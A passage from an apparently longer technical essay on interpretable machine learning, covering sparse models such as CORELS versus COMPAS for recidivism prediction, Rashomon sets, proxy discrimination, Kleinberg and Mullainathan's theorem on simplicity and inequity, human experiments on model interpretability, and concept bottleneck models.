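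They propose sparse weights as a remedy, since an input with zero weight drops out of an inequality. This works well in the loan network, where each hidden unit uses three of the four inputs, but they report no experiments on the idea. In deeper networks, the benefit shrinks with each layer. If every unit has three incoming connections, an inequality can involve 3 inputs in the first hidden layer, 9 in the second and 27 in the third.

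## What is lost when inputs are dropped

Explaining a trained network with only a few inputs does not change its decisions. Training a network on fewer inputs can change them, and people usually expect its predictions to be less accurate. In one of the most disputed uses of prediction software, however, almost no accuracy is lost.

### Two inputs against 137

US courts use COMPAS, a commercial program, to estimate whether a defendant will commit another crime. It has assessed over a million offenders since 1998, according to Dartmouth's *Court Software May Be No More Accurate than Web Survey Takers* (2018). COMPAS uses 137 inputs. In *The Accuracy, Fairness, and Limits of Predicting Recidivism*, Dressel and Farid (2018) found that a linear model did nearly as well with two inputs, age and number of previous convictions. They also asked untrained people online to predict reoffending from seven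 facts about each defendant. These people were right 67% of the time, compared with 65% for COMPAS, according to Inverse's *Common Computer Program Is Just as Bad as People at Predicting Recidivism*.

Angelino, Larus-Stone and colleagues (2017), in *Learning Certifiably Optimal Rule Lists for Categorical Data*, had already obtained a similar result with rule lists. A rule list is a series of if-then rules in which the first rule that fits a case decides it. Their program, CORELS, minimises

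share of wrong predictions + λ × (number of rules)

With λ = 0.005 and 6,217 training cases, a rule has to prevent about 31 errors to be worth adding. CORELS chose from about 122 conditions, which allow 1.8 million ordered lists of three. Later rules can't undo the errors of earlier ones, so if the first few rules already score worse than the best complete list found so far, CORELS skips every list that starts with them. Once every list has been checked or skipped, the best one found is provably optimal for the training data and those conditions.

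When CORELS could use only age and prior offences, it produced this list:

- If the defendant has more than three prior offences, predict a new charge.
- Otherwise, if the defendant is under 25 and has two or three, predict a new charge.
- Otherwise, predict no new charge.

The data covered 6,907 people in Broward County, Florida, 46% of whom faced a new charge within two years. Lists that could also use sex correctly predicted the outcome for 66.5% of people in the test sets. COMPAS was correct for 66.0%, counting a score of 5 or more out of 10 as a prediction of a new charge. Accuracy varied by almost two percentage points between test sets, so this half-point difference means little. Random forests and seven other methods did no better. The two-input list was also about as accurate as COMPAS.

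Predicting "no new charge" for everyone would have been right 54% of the time, so none of these methods predicts very well. The tie may be better evidence that reoffending is hard to predict from any of this information than that two facts contain all the useful information. The comparison is also somewhat unfair to COMPAS, because Angelino and colleagues trained their lists on people from the same county, and reducing the COMPAS score to yes or no discards the difference between a 5 and a 10. Holsinger, Lowenkamp and colleagues, several of them at the Administrative Office of the US Courts, disputed Dressel and Farid's conclusions about COMPAS and statistical prediction in general in a rejoinder.

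The methods differed more when Angelino and colleagues used them to predict whether New York police would find a weapon on someone they frisked or searched. In one data set, police found a weapon in about 5% of cases. Accuracy is a poor measure here, because always predicting "no weapon" would be right about 95% of the time. Logistic regression and two other methods detected the most weapons but raised the most false alarms. CORELS detected fewer weapons and raised relatively few false alarms. Whether that result is a loss depends on how someone weighs a missed weapon against a needless search.

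### Why a simple model may be good enough

In *Stop Explaining Black Box Machine Learning Models for High Stakes Decisions*, Rudin (2018) calls it a myth that accuracy and interpretability necessarily conflict. Rudin, a computer scientist at Duke University who also worked on CORELS, makes this claim mainly about structured data with meaningful inputs, such as criminal records or patient files. On such data, she writes, deep networks and large collections of trees often do no better than logistic regression or rule lists once the data is well prepared. She accepts that some high-stakes task might require a black box, but had not encountered one.

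Her best argument is that people find problems in their data when they can read their models. In a project to predict failures in New York City's electrical grid, the algorithms differed by at most 1% on a fixed data set. Because the team could read its models, it found errors in the data and false assumptions about where the data came from. Correcting these improved the predictions much more than changing the algorithm did, and the most accurate models at the end were sparse.

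Using fewer inputs also reduces the chance of data-entry errors. If a clerk gets 1% of answers wrong, independently of one another, a form with 130 answers has a 73% chance of containing at least one error, compared with 3% for a form with three answers. Tests on clean data don't measure this advantage.

Semenova, Rudin and Parr (2019), in *A Study in Rashomon Curves and Volumes*, offer a theoretical reason to expect good simple models. Many different models often fit the same data almost equally well. They call these models the Rashomon set, after the film in which four people describe the same crime differently. It contains every model f for which

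error of f ≤ error of the best model + θ

where θ is the extra error that someone is willing to accept. The Rashomon ratio is the share of all available models that belong to this set. If it is large, at least one of the good models is likely to be simple.

Suppose that 1% of 100,000 models are good, and that the simple models are a random sample of the 100,000. With 526 simple models, the chance that none is good is about 0.99⁵²⁶, or 0.5%. If only 0.1% of the models are good, it takes about 5,200 simple models to be as sure that at least one is good.

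Semenova, Rudin and Parr acknowledge that real simple models aren't a random sample. There are 65,536 ways to assign yes or no to the loan network's sixteen applicants, and 137 of them differ from the network's decisions for at most two applicants. A random sample of sixteen assignments would have only a 3% chance of including one of these. But the sixteen assignments that depend only on income and payment record do include one, which approves applicants with a high income and no missed payment. The simple models are better here than the theory would predict, though in other tasks they can be much worse.

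Another of their theorems replaces the random sample with the assumption that every good complex model has a simple model close to it. This is plausible for some kinds of simplicity, such as approximating a smooth curve by many small steps, but much less plausible for models with few inputs, because a function of three inputs can't come close to one that depends strongly on a hundred. They also note that nobody can measure how many models are good on all future cases. They suggest trying several standard algorithms instead. If all of them do about equally well without overfitting, it is probably worth searching for a simple model.

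Noise may explain why this happens so often with data about people. *A Path to Simpler Models Starts With Noise* (Semenova, Chen and colleagues, 2023) considers outcomes that are flipped by chance. If a model is wrong in 10% of cases and chance flips 20% of the outcomes, its error rate rises to 26% (0.1 × 0.8 + 0.9 × 0.2). The variance of its errors rises from 0.09 to 0.19, so its performance on the training data becomes a less reliable guide to new cases. Analysts who notice this on validation data switch to simpler models, such as shallower decision trees. These smaller families of models had larger Rashomon ratios on 19 data sets. The recidivism results fit this account well, because whether someone faces a new charge within two years depends partly on later events, such as finding a job.

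### Many weak signals

Few inputs do badly when each input carries a little independent information. Suppose each of many yes/no inputs matches the correct answer 55% of the time, and the inputs make their errors independently. A model that follows the majority of its inputs would have this accuracy:

| Inputs used | Accuracy |
|---|---|
| 1 | 55% |
| 3 | 57% |
| 9 | 62% |
| 101 | 84% |
| 1,001 | 99.9% |

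In the large models, each input contributes little, and using only a few works much less well than using all of them. An explanation that names the top three inputs would be arbitrary, because all the inputs matter equally.

Tan and colleagues had this kind of problem in mind when they objected to methods that look for a few strong inputs. Even their own method kept most of the genes in their data.

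Results on ordinary tables are mixed. In Ledent and Liu's comparison, logistic regression matched or nearly matched XGBoost on four of six data sets, including the one on recidivism, but was clearly behind on income and credit risk. The logistic regression was simple in form but not limited to a few inputs, so a model using only a few might have done worse. The credit result is evidence against applying Rudin's view to every high-stakes table, because lending is a decision that people want to check. It doesn't show that lenders need a black box, because Ledent and Liu's own model, which adds up readable curves, made up more than half of the difference.

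### Choosing between near-copies

The gains from adding inputs disappear when the inputs duplicate one another. If the 101 inputs in the last example were exact copies, their majority would still be right only 55% of the time. Dropping 100 of them would not reduce accuracy, but which one to keep would be arbitrary.

Near-copies are common in real data. Suppose a bank has two records of each applicant's income, one from payslips and one from the tax office, and they lead to different predictions for only 20 of 1,000 applicants. A method that keeps only one record must choose between them based on those 20. If the two are equally good, the choice is random. Even if payslips give the right prediction in 60% of disagreements in the long run, the tax record will do better in 13% of samples of this size and tie in another 12%.

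Penalizing weights doesn't always determine which inputs a network uses. If two inputs are identical and the best total weight is 2, the lasso penalty is the same for weights of 2 and 0, 0 and 2, or 1 and 1. An auditor who learns that the network doesn't use tax records therefore shouldn't conclude that the information in them has no effect, since it may enter through the payslips.

The CORELS lists were fairly stable. With age and prior offences as the only inputs, CORELS found the same list in all ten training sets. This is a lenient test, because any two of these sets share eight-ninths of their cases. When sex was also available, most lists predicted no new charge for a 24-year-old with two prior offences, but three of the ten, which differed from the rest by only one rule, predicted a new charge. Angelino and colleagues found that the lists varied more when a lower λ allowed longer lists.

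One remedy is to measure an input's importance across many good models instead of one. *Shapley variable importance cloud for interpretable machine learning* does this with the Broward County data, using 350 nearly optimal logistic regressions with six inputs, including race. If an input matters in some of these models but not others, its presence in any one of them is weak evidence about reoffending, though it can still be good evidence about what that model uses.

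### Dropping a protected attribute

A bank that removes race or sex from its inputs often keeps proxies for them. In an invented set of 200 past loan applicants, loan officers approved 70 of the 100 in group A and 40 of the 100 in group B, and within each group the postcode made no difference.

| Home | Group A | Group B | Approved in the past |
|---|---|---|---|
| Inside the postcode | 20 | 80 | 46% |
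| Outside the postcode | 80 | 20 | 64% |

The bank now trains a model to imitate these decisions, with the postcode but not the group as an input. The most accurate yes/no model approves everyone outside the postcode and refuses everyone inside it, so it approves 80% of group A and 20% of group B. This gap of 60 percentage points is twice the 30-point gap in the loan officers' decisions. If the group were also an input, the most accurate model would approve all of group A and none of group B, so removing the group reduces the gap from 100 points to 60.

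The same example shows why selection is not evidence of a cause. The postcode had no effect on the loan officers' decisions, since an applicant from group B had a 40% chance of approval at any address. A selection method would still keep the postcode because it predicts those decisions. Once the bank uses the model, the postcode does affect who gets a loan.

Something similar may have happened in Broward County. Angelino and colleagues let CORELS use race, but none of its optimal lists did. The lists still wrongly predicted a new charge more often for Black defendants than for white ones, and more often missed white defendants who did face one. COMPAS had the same pattern. In 2016 the news organisation ProPublica reported that Black defendants who did not reoffend were nearly twice as likely as white ones to be classified as higher risk, as *Algorithmic fairness* recounts. On average, Black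 defendants in the data were younger and had 4.4 past crimes, compared with 2.6 for white defendants, so a rule based on age and prior offences will flag them more often. These inputs may be both proxies for race and useful predictors. A criminal record reflects both what a person did and how closely the police were watching, and the data don't separate the two.

A proxy can also depend on an input that the original model doesn't use directly. ProPublica fitted a linear model to the COMPAS scores, found that it depended on race, and concluded that COMPAS did too. Rudin objects that COMPAS may depend on race only through race's correlations with age and criminal history. In that case, race in the linear model was standing in for inputs that COMPAS combines nonlinearly. Someone with access to COMPAS could test whether it uses race directly by changing only that input and running it again, but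 the program is proprietary, so outsiders couldn't do this.

### A theorem about simplicity and fairness

So far, dropping inputs has meant giving up some accuracy, or none, for a model that people can check. It can also make the model less fair, though many people expect the opposite. Kleinberg and Mullainathan proved in *Simplicity Creates Inequity* (2018) that, under certain assumptions, every simple rule for ranking people is both less accurate and less fair than some more complex rule.

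They consider an organisation that admits a fraction of its applicants, as an employer or a college does. Each applicant has a list of inputs x and a true value f(x), such as later performance. Applicants belong to an advantaged group A or a disadvantaged group D. The theorem assumes the following:

- **Group has no effect of its own.** Two applicants with the same inputs have the same value, whichever group they belong to.
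- **Disadvantage holds at every level.** Whenever f(x) > f(x′), the ratio of A to D is higher among applicants with inputs x than among those with x′.
- **There are no coincidences.** Different sets of applicants don't happen to have exactly the same average value. Tiny random changes to the values would ensure this.
- **The rule reports true averages.** It sorts applicants into cells and gives everyone in a cell the cell's average value. The organisation admits people from the highest-scoring cells first.

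A rule that sorts applicants into cells is simple if each cell fixes the values of some inputs and lets the others vary, and if at least one cell contains applicants of different value. Keeping only a few inputs produces such cells, and so does a small decision tree.

Efficiency is the average value of the people admitted, and equity is the share of them who belong to group D. One rule strictly improves on another if it is at least as good on both measures for every number of places, and better on both for at least one number. The theorem is that every simple rule can be strictly improved.

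Kleinberg and Mullainathan give the example of a college that stops reading application essays. With invented numbers, its applicants might look like this:

| Grades | Essay | Value | Group A | Group D |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| good | good | 90 | 40 | 10 |
| good | weak | 60 | 30 | 20 |
| weak | good | 40 | 20 | 30 |
| weak | weak | 10 | 10 | 40 |

The ratio of A to D falls from 4 in the top row to 0.25 in the bottom row, so the disadvantage condition holds. If the college uses only grades, the 100 applicants with good grades form one cell with an average value of 75, and 30% of them belong to group D. The college can improve this rule by taking the ten group D applicants with good grades and good essays out of the cell and admitting them first. The next table gives the average value of those admitted and the share from group D. The last column is for a college that uses grades and essays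 and ignores group membership.

| Places | Grades only | Grades, with the ten ranked first | Grades and essays |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 75, 30% | 90, 100% | 90, 20% |
| 50 | 75, 30% | 76.7, 38% | 90, 20% |
| 100 | 75, 30% | 75, 30% | 75, 30% |

Ranking the ten applicants first is never worse than using grades alone and is sometimes better on both measures. Under the grades-only rule, these applicants could not use their essays to show their ability.

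The proof uses the same idea. If a cell contains both groups, it moves up some of the best applicants from D or moves down some of the weakest from A. The difficult case is a rule whose mixed cells each contain only one group. Here the disadvantage condition guarantees that some applicants from A score higher than applicants from D with identical inputs, and moving a few of them improves the rule.

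The second result is that simplification can create an incentive to use group membership. If the college knows both grades and essays, group membership adds no information about an applicant's value. If it knows only grades, applicants with good grades have an average value of 77 in group A and 70 in group D, because a larger share of those in A also have good essays. A college that cares only about efficiency would then admit applicants with good grades from A first. With 50 places, this would raise the average value of those admitted from 75 to 77 and leave nobody admitted from D.

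Kleinberg and Mullainathan see a parallel in a field experiment by Agan and Starr on laws that prevent employers from asking job applicants about criminal records. Racial differences in callbacks increased after the laws took effect. One interpretation is that employers relied more on race when they could no longer ask about records.

With a strict limit on the number of inputs, group membership can even be the best input to keep. Suppose applicants need at least two of three skills to be qualified. People in group A have each skill independently with probability 0.9, people in group D with probability 0.1, and the groups are equally large. If an employer can use only one input to hire half the applicants, selecting by one of the skills would make 91% of those hired qualified. Selecting by group would raise this to 97%, although group membership has no effect on anyone's qualification. This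 is a stronger version of the postcode example, because group membership predicts qualification better than any one of the three skills that determine it.

### Replies open to defenders of simple models

The theorem shows that some more complex rule is better on both measures, but not that every more complex rule is. In the college example, the rule that uses grades and essays is more efficient than grades alone, but with 50 places it admits a smaller share from group D, 20% instead of 30%. The theorem therefore doesn't justify replacing a short rule with just any accurate black box.

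The improvements in the proof also treat people differently according to their group, so an organisation can't use these improvements where the law forbids such treatment. Kleinberg and Mullainathan answer that the groups may differ in something an organisation can lawfully consider, such as region or schooling, and that lawmakers should know what is lost under a ban. This is a fair answer for college admissions in general, but not much help to a lender that may not use the attribute.

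A strict improvement can also be too small to matter, because the proof relies on moving a very small share of applicants. For a somewhat broader class of rules, Kleinberg and Mullainathan show that the improvement may require putting applicants with identical inputs into different cells, for instance at random, which would be hard to justify to the people affected.

The theorem also assumes that every cell's true average is known. In practice, someone has to estimate it from the cases in the cell, and smaller cells have fewer cases. Semenova, Chen and colleagues describe how a complex rule can do worse than a simple one on new applicants when outcomes are noisy. Kleinberg and Mullainathan mention overfitting as a legitimate reason to simplify, and regard the lost equity as a drawback of doing so.

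The disadvantage condition is also demanding. It depends on the ratio of the groups at every level of value, so a higher average value for group A isn't enough. In one example, A's average is 0.182 and D's is 0.174, but D has more of the very best applicants, and there is a simple rule for this population that can't be strictly improved. Checking the condition before applying the theorem to real applicants would require knowing their values.

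The theorem also does not cover linear models, which include many scorecards. A linear model can give as many different scores as the true function, and a score of 60 may not be the average value of the people who receive it. Kleinberg and Mullainathan leave open whether a similar result holds for them. Their theorem therefore applies to a short decision tree for loans, but not to the scorecard that reproduced the loan network's decisions.

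Developers can also train short models to be fairer, and *Learning Fair Rule Lists* (2019) builds on CORELS to do this. If the resulting rule is simple in Kleinberg and Mullainathan's sense and their assumptions hold, a better complex rule still exists, but the organisation may be unable to find it or to explain it to a refused applicant.

The theorem's definitions of efficiency and equity don't consider whether anyone can check the rule. Angelino and colleagues claim only that the fairness of a transparent model is much easier to debate, not that their lists are fair. Anyone can read the two-input list and argue about whether courts should hold being under 25 against a defendant. The argument over COMPAS was partly about whether the program used race at all.

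## Whether people understand and check few-input models better

The fact that anyone can read the two-input rule about reoffending doesn't show that a judge who has it decides better, or that an auditor finds more of its errors. Experiments with people have measured four separate outcomes:

- whether people can predict what a model will do
- whether they trust it and follow its advice
- whether they notice when it makes a large mistake
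- how good their own final decisions are

A person can do well on one of these and badly on another. For example, someone who can work out every decision the loan network makes may still accept the wrong ones.

### Pricing apartments with two inputs or eight

Poursabzi-Sangdeh, Wortman Vaughan and colleagues (2018), in *Manipulating and Measuring Model Interpretability*, ran four experiments with 3,800 people recruited online, and registered their hypotheses in advance. Participants estimated what apartments on New York's Upper West Side had sold for, with help from a linear model. In the main design, chance decided whether a person's model used two inputs or eight, and whether its weights were visible or hidden. The two-input model was

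price = $350,000 × bathrooms + $1,000 × square feet − $260,000

The two-input model predicted a price of $1,015,000 for an apartment with one bathroom and 925 square feet, which participants saw rounded to $1.0 million. The apartment had sold for $925,000. The eight-input model also used the numbers of bedrooms and rooms, the days on the market, the maintenance fee, and the distances to the subway and a school.

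Everyone saw all eight facts about each apartment, and with one exception, the researchers chose apartments for which the two models gave the same rounded price. Differences in behaviour therefore came from how the model looked, not how accurate it was. This design also removes a common drawback of using few inputs, lower accuracy.

The first experiment had 1,250 participants, about a fifth of whom had no model. After practising on ten apartments, those with a model went through twelve new ones. For each, they guessed what the model would predict, saw its prediction, and then gave their own estimate of the price.

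### Predicting what the model will do

People with the visible two-input model guessed its predictions best. The test statistic implies a lead of about 0.9 standard deviations over the other groups, a large effect. People with the visible eight-input model guessed worst, so showing the weights helped with two inputs but hurt with eight. Both results appeared again in the second experiment, in which 750 new participants saw the same apartments at a tenth of the price, closer to what homes cost elsewhere in the United States.

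In a pilot for a later experiment, some people who could see the two-input model's weights gave estimates close to its prediction before they were shown that prediction. Poursabzi-Sangdeh and colleagues suspect that these people had memorised the model's prices for a bathroom and a square foot from earlier apartments. Few people could memorise eight weights in this way.

Having few inputs does not make a model easy to check, however, if its calculation is long. In *Assessing the Local Interpretability of Machine Learning Models*, Slack, Friedler and colleagues (2019) asked 1,000 people to work through three kinds of model by hand, and analysed the answers of the 930 who passed an attention check and said they had tried. Every model had only two, three or five inputs. Participants followed the decision tree as a flow chart. For the logistic regression and the tiny neural network, they filled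 in the multiplications and sums on a form. They then had to say what the model would decide if one input changed slightly, without a form for redoing the calculation.

| Model | Correct output | Correct "what if" answer | Both correct |
|---|---|---|---|
| Decision tree | 77% | 77% | 64% |
| Logistic regression | 64% | 62% | 46% |
| Neural network | 60% | 54% | 36% |

Guessing would be right half the time on each question, and people's "what if" answers for the neural network were not significantly better. Working through the network once took some people over half an hour. The number of operations explains part of the difference. In one example, a tree needs 17 operations for one case and 32 for another, because the second case ends up deeper in the tree. Accuracy clearly fell as the number of operations rose for trees, but showed no clear trend within the other two kinds of model.

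These results come from people doing the network's arithmetic on paper. A network with two numeric inputs can also be shown as a single heat map, and someone with the map could have answered both questions by finding two points on it. Slack and colleagues didn't test this, so their study shows only that a list of calculations is a poor way to present a small network, not that people can't understand one.

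Lage, Chen and colleagues (2019), in *An Evaluation of the Human-Interpretability of Explanation*, measured which kinds of complexity slow people down. Their participants read sets of if-then rules about which foods or medicines suited various aliens, a subject on which nobody has prior knowledge. The researchers timed the correct answers:

| Change to the rules | Extra time per answer |
|---|---|
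| One more line | about 1 second |
| One more item in each line's conclusion | 1.6 to 2.4 seconds |
| One more newly defined concept | about 6 seconds |
| One more repetition of the same conditions | no significant change |

People were also 8 to 13 seconds faster when the rules spelled out a combination of conditions each time than when they named it once and used the name later. This counts against attempts to make networks readable by naming their hidden units, as Mirkes did with "government is inadequate" in the election rules. A name shortens the text, but the reader has to look up what it means. Names may still help someone who uses the same rules every day, which nobody in this experiment did.

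None of these changes had a significant effect on accuracy. Lage and colleagues had told participants to put accuracy before speed, and they think participants therefore dealt with any difficulty by taking more time. They also excluded everyone who failed the practice questions, which left 367 of 900 people, so the results describe readers who are good at following rules.

Questions about what would change the model's answer took people 9 to 21 seconds longer than simple predictions, and they got more of them wrong. People had the same trouble with Slack and colleagues' neural network. Yet these "what if" questions are the ones a refused applicant or an auditor is most likely to ask. A computer can answer them by running the model twice, so it makes little sense to ask a person to answer them by reading weights.

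Short explanations of a complicated model can also help. *Evaluating Explainable AI* (2020), which collected over 2,100 responses, reports that LIME improved people's predictions of a model's behaviour on tabular data, in both original and altered cases. Showing similar examples improved predictions about altered cases for both text and tabular data.

### When the black box is no harder to predict

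In *It's Just Not That Simple* (2022), Bell, Solano-Kamaiko and colleagues tested 168 people from schools and 168 from the property business, who were closer to the people who might use such models at work. Some models used data with 33 variables to predict which Portuguese students would fail. Others used data with 20 variables to predict which houses in King County, Washington, would sell for $645,000 or more. Each participant used one model that researchers usually call interpretable (a decision tree or a linear regression) and one black box (a random forest, with or without SHAP values). For each model, they predicted the output in one case and named the input that mattered most to the model overall.

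The interpretable models had no significant advantage on either task. People predicted the output best when they used a black box, without SHAP values for the student data and with SHAP values for the housing data. They did worst at naming the most important input when they used the decision tree. Many picked the input at the top of the tree or at the end of a branch, even though the instructions stated how important each input was.

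Because everyone saw a ranking of the inputs, including people with a black box, the study could only compare a ranking alone with a ranking plus a diagram or formula. The tasks may have required only a short list of important inputs. Each person also answered only one question of each kind per model, and a non-significant difference on so few answers doesn't prove that the models are equally clear. Bell and colleagues admit that some participants misunderstood the task about the most important input and named the one that mattered most in the case in front of them.

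About a third of the time, participants reported that a system confused them. In the education study, confused people were much worse at predicting the output, except with the black box without SHAP values, which gave them the least to read. People who weren't confused did best when they had more information. The study can't show whether confusion made people perform badly or whether people who found the task hard reported confusion afterwards.

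### Trusting the model and following its advice

Poursabzi-Sangdeh and colleagues expected people to follow the visible two-input model more closely than the hidden eight-input one. They measured how far each person's final estimate was from the model's prediction, and found no significant difference between the two models in any of the three experiments that tested this. They had planned the first experiment to detect a difference of $50,000, so it could have missed a smaller one.

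In the third experiment, with 999 participants, they also measured how far people moved towards the model's advice:

weight of advice = |final estimate − first estimate| / |model's prediction − first estimate|

Someone who first says $800,000, sees a prediction of $1.2 million and settles on $1 million has moved halfway to the prediction, so their weight of advice is 0.5. This measure didn't differ significantly between the two models either. It also didn't matter whether the researchers labelled the hidden eight-input model a "model" or a "human expert".

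In the first experiment, people reported slightly more confidence in the visible two-input model, by a quarter of a point on a five-point scale, but their estimates followed it no more closely. A survey that collected only ratings would therefore have recorded a benefit that did not appear in their estimates. In the second experiment, the difference in confidence was no longer significant.

One possible reason is that the two-input model looked too simple. Its users could see six facts about each apartment that it ignored, and nobody told them that using those facts would hardly improve the predictions. The eight-input model's problem was that it subtracted money for each additional room, which looks like a mistake but corrected for overlap with the numbers of bedrooms and bathrooms.

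Kulesza, Stumpf and colleagues (2013), in *Too Much, Too Little, or Just Right?*, found stronger signs that people distrust an oversimplified explanation. They gave 17 people song recommendations from a system that combined 100 decision trees with data on similar listeners. The explanations varied in truthfulness and in how much of the system they covered. The least truthful version replaced the 100 trees with a rule about a single song feature, such as loudness, much as a very short surrogate would.

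The three people with the lowest trust all had this version. One of them complained that "it says loudness again" and could not see why the system would ignore everything else. The fullest and most truthful explanations produced three of the four best scores for understanding, and most people who had them also trusted them. Explanations that were truthful but covered little of the system produced some of the worst scores. Only four or five people saw each version, so these effects are not reliable and need follow-up, but they count against the idea that the shortest explanation is always the safest.

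Every participant had a sheet that listed all of the system's inputs, but each of them at some point assumed that the system used information it didn't have, such as the lyrics or the singer's tone of voice. So giving people a short, complete list of inputs doesn't guarantee that they will believe it is complete.

Longer rules can also be more convincing. *On Cognitive Preferences and the Plausibility of Rule-based Models* (2018) illustrates this with a description of an elephant. "It has a trunk" is enough to tell an elephant from other animals, but "heavy, large, grey, with big ears, tusks and a trunk" describes one much better. In data on mushrooms, a rule with one condition, a foul smell, identifies 2,160 poisonous specimens without flagging any edible ones. A rule with five conditions, including a white veil and closely spaced gills, identifies 2,192. The longer rule is just as general,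 and it gives people more features to compare with a real mushroom. In earlier medical research, experts found rules more plausible when they came with supporting facts that the prediction didn't need.

How people rate a rule also depends on which inputs it contains. In an earlier study, people rated rules about the quality of life in cities. They liked the rule that cities which have hosted the Summer Olympics have a high quality of life, but disliked one that required at least 18 bands and more than one airline founded in 2000, although it also fitted the data well.

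The paper describes five experiments, in which 390 online workers gave 2,958 judgements. In 2,056 of these, they compared two rules, usually a short one and a longer one. The rest were about how relevant individual inputs and conditions seemed. In the comparisons, workers chose the rule that seemed more plausible and were told they didn't have to check whether it was true. Since a false rule can sound better than a true one, these judgements show which explanations people will accept, but don't give a lender or an auditor evidence that an explanation is faithful to a model.

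### Noticing a large mistake

The apartment model added $350,000 for every bathroom, however few bedrooms there were, and anyone could see this weakness in its formula. To exploit it, Poursabzi-Sangdeh and colleagues invented a 726-square-foot apartment with one bedroom and three bathrooms. The two-input formula prices it at $1,516,000, and both models showed $1.5 million.

People who could see the weights corrected this price *less* than people who couldn't. The published analysis of the first experiment implies a gap of about $37,000. This is a small effect, less than 1% of the variation between people's answers, but it runs against the usual expectation that visible workings help people catch errors. The researchers then looked for the cause:

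| Experiment | Participants | What was different | Effect of visible weights on correcting the price |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1,250 | original New York prices | less correction |
| 2 | 750 | prices divided by ten | less correction |
| 3 | 999 | people gave their own estimate before they met the model | no significant effect |
| 4 | 800 | half the people got a warning about unusual apartments | less correction without the warning, no significant effect with it |

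The warning drew attention to the odd combination of bedrooms and bathrooms. Without the warning, the gap in the fourth experiment was about 0.4 standard deviations. The researchers think the gap arose because a display full of numbers distracts people from the apartment itself. They also suspect anchoring, the tendency to stay close to a number you already have in mind. In the first two experiments, people who understood the formula guessed correctly that the model would predict a very high number, and that guess was still on the screen when they gave their own estimate. People who couldn't see the weights wrongly assumed that the model would adjust for the odd layout, so they guessed lower and had a better starting point.

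This harm came from showing the weights, not from using few inputs. The number of inputs had no significant effect on the correction in the first experiment but did in the next two. Poursabzi-Sangdeh and colleagues didn't consider the effect strong, and used only two-input models in the fourth experiment. A lender that wants staff to catch errors could therefore keep a short model but present it differently. Based on the experiments, it could ask staff for their own estimates first and flag unusual cases. The researchers also propose hiding the weights until someone asks for them, but didn't test this.

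### The quality of the final decision

On ordinary apartments, having a model affected people's errors much more than being able to see how it worked. People with any of the four versions made errors about 1.1 standard deviations smaller than people with no model. The differences between the versions were small, although people with the visible eight-input model did somewhat worse than those with the other three. On average, people with a model would have done better by copying its prediction than by adjusting it.

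The advantage reversed for a real one-bedroom apartment with two bathrooms, which had sold for $649,000 but which the two-input model priced at $1.19 million. People who had a model priced the apartment more accurately than the model did, but it misled them enough that they were less accurate than people who had no model.

Designers should therefore get people to follow an accurate model more closely if they want good decisions on ordinary cases, and to deviate from it more readily if they worry about rare mistakes. Using two inputs instead of eight didn't lead people to do either. People need to know whether a case is ordinary or one of the rare ones the model gets wrong, and they can't learn that from a short formula without also looking carefully at the case.

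### From online workers to professional auditors

Most participants in these experiments were online workers with a few minutes of training and nothing at stake. *On Cognitive Preferences and the Plausibility of Rule-based Models* reviews research on crowdsourcing and suggests that these workers are about as good with numbers as students and show the same biases, but learn more slowly and may struggle with complex tasks. Bell and colleagues recruited people from the relevant professions, but their participants spent only nine or ten minutes on the questions and had no connection to the students or houses in the data.

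Some of these difficulties should matter less to an auditor. Slack and colleagues' participants multiplied out a network by hand, but few auditors would do that when they could run it on thousands of cases. An auditor who spends a week with a model can also learn what its named concepts mean, so the extra seconds that Lage and colleagues measured are unimportant.

Distraction and anchoring may well affect professionals too. Lage and colleagues cite a 2015 study of software that advises doctors, in which very detailed explanations increased trust but also led to over-reliance, while short explanations or none prevented over-reliance but reduced trust. A loan officer who handles fifty files a day works much like the people pricing apartments, so the apartment-pricing results probably apply better to that officer than to an examiner who inspects the model once a year.

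Poursabzi-Sangdeh and colleagues themselves did work similar to an examiner's. They read the model's weights, found the flaw in how it handled bathrooms, and used it to construct cases that the model would get wrong. They note that this would have been harder with a black box. Seeing the weights helped them judge the model, although it had distracted people who were judging one apartment. This is only one example, from people who had built the model and knew what to look for, but it is the closest any of these experiments came to an audit.

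None of the experiments asked participants to find out whether a model used a forbidden input or a proxy for one. The nearest test is Ribeiro and colleagues' study of wolves and huskies. Fewer students trusted the flawed classifier after seeing LIME's explanations, but the study had no comparison group. The models were also small. The apartment experiments compared weighted sums of two and eight inputs, and people already found eight visible weights hard to use. The experiments don't measure how much an auditor gains when a lender cuts a network from 500 inputs to 20, which are still too many to keep in mind but few enough to trace back to the lender's records one by one.

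## When single inputs carry no meaning: sparsity inside the network

An auditor can trace an income figure back to a payslip but has nothing to trace a pixel back to. The same pixel may show part of a dog in one photograph and part of a sofa in the next. If the camera moves slightly, many pixel values along the dog's outline change, although the dog is the same.

Single sound samples mean even less. Many speech systems receive 16,000 measurements of air pressure per second. A steady 440-hertz tone repeats about every 36 measurements, so starting the recording 18 measurements (about a thousandth of a second) later turns nearly every peak into a trough. This changes almost all the inputs, but nobody could hear the difference. Word fragments carry a little more meaning, but "port" contributes something different to "airport", "report" and "support".

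When single inputs mean nothing to people, even a short list of them doesn't give a reason people can check. Image classifiers can confidently classify an image from a scattered 5% of its pixels that look meaningless to people, and the proven explanations of handwritten digits contained over a hundred pixels. Text is easier to explain when whole sentences count as inputs, as in context attribution, but a list of sentences shows where an answer came from, not how the model used them.

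What matters in these cases is what the network builds from its inputs, such as edges from neighbouring pixels and shapes from edges. Researchers have therefore tried to keep sparsity but apply it to these intermediate variables. If z(x) is the list of intermediate variables in case x, the aim is an output that depends on only a few of them:

F(x) = g(z_S(x))

Two cases with the same values of z_S still get the same output. But each intermediate variable may depend on every input, so the auditor can no longer rule out any pixel or word. Someone also has to name the intermediate variables.

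### Concepts that people name in advance

One solution is to choose the names first. In 2020 Pang Wei Koh and colleagues described *concept bottleneck models*, which first predict a list of concepts chosen by people and then compute the decision from those concepts alone. For knee X-rays, the concepts were clinical findings such as bone spurs and a narrowed joint space, and the output was the severity of arthritis. For photographs of birds, they were 112 attributes, such as wing colour, and the output was the species. Training can minimise

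loss on the decision + λ × (loss on concept 1 + loss on concept 2 + …)

Someone has to label the concepts in the training data, which is expensive, and the model can't explicitly use a concept that nobody thought of. But a doctor who sees that the model has wrongly reported a bone spur can correct that value and get a new decision. Koh's models were about as accurate as ordinary networks on the X-rays and somewhat less accurate on the birds.

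The weakness is that a concept score is a number between 0 and 1, which can carry more information than a yes or no. Suppose a model has one concept, "red wings", and must tell four species apart:

| Species | Red wings? | Concept score |
|---|---|---|
| A | yes | 0.95 |
| B | yes | 0.85 |
| C | no | 0.15 |
| D | no | 0.05 |

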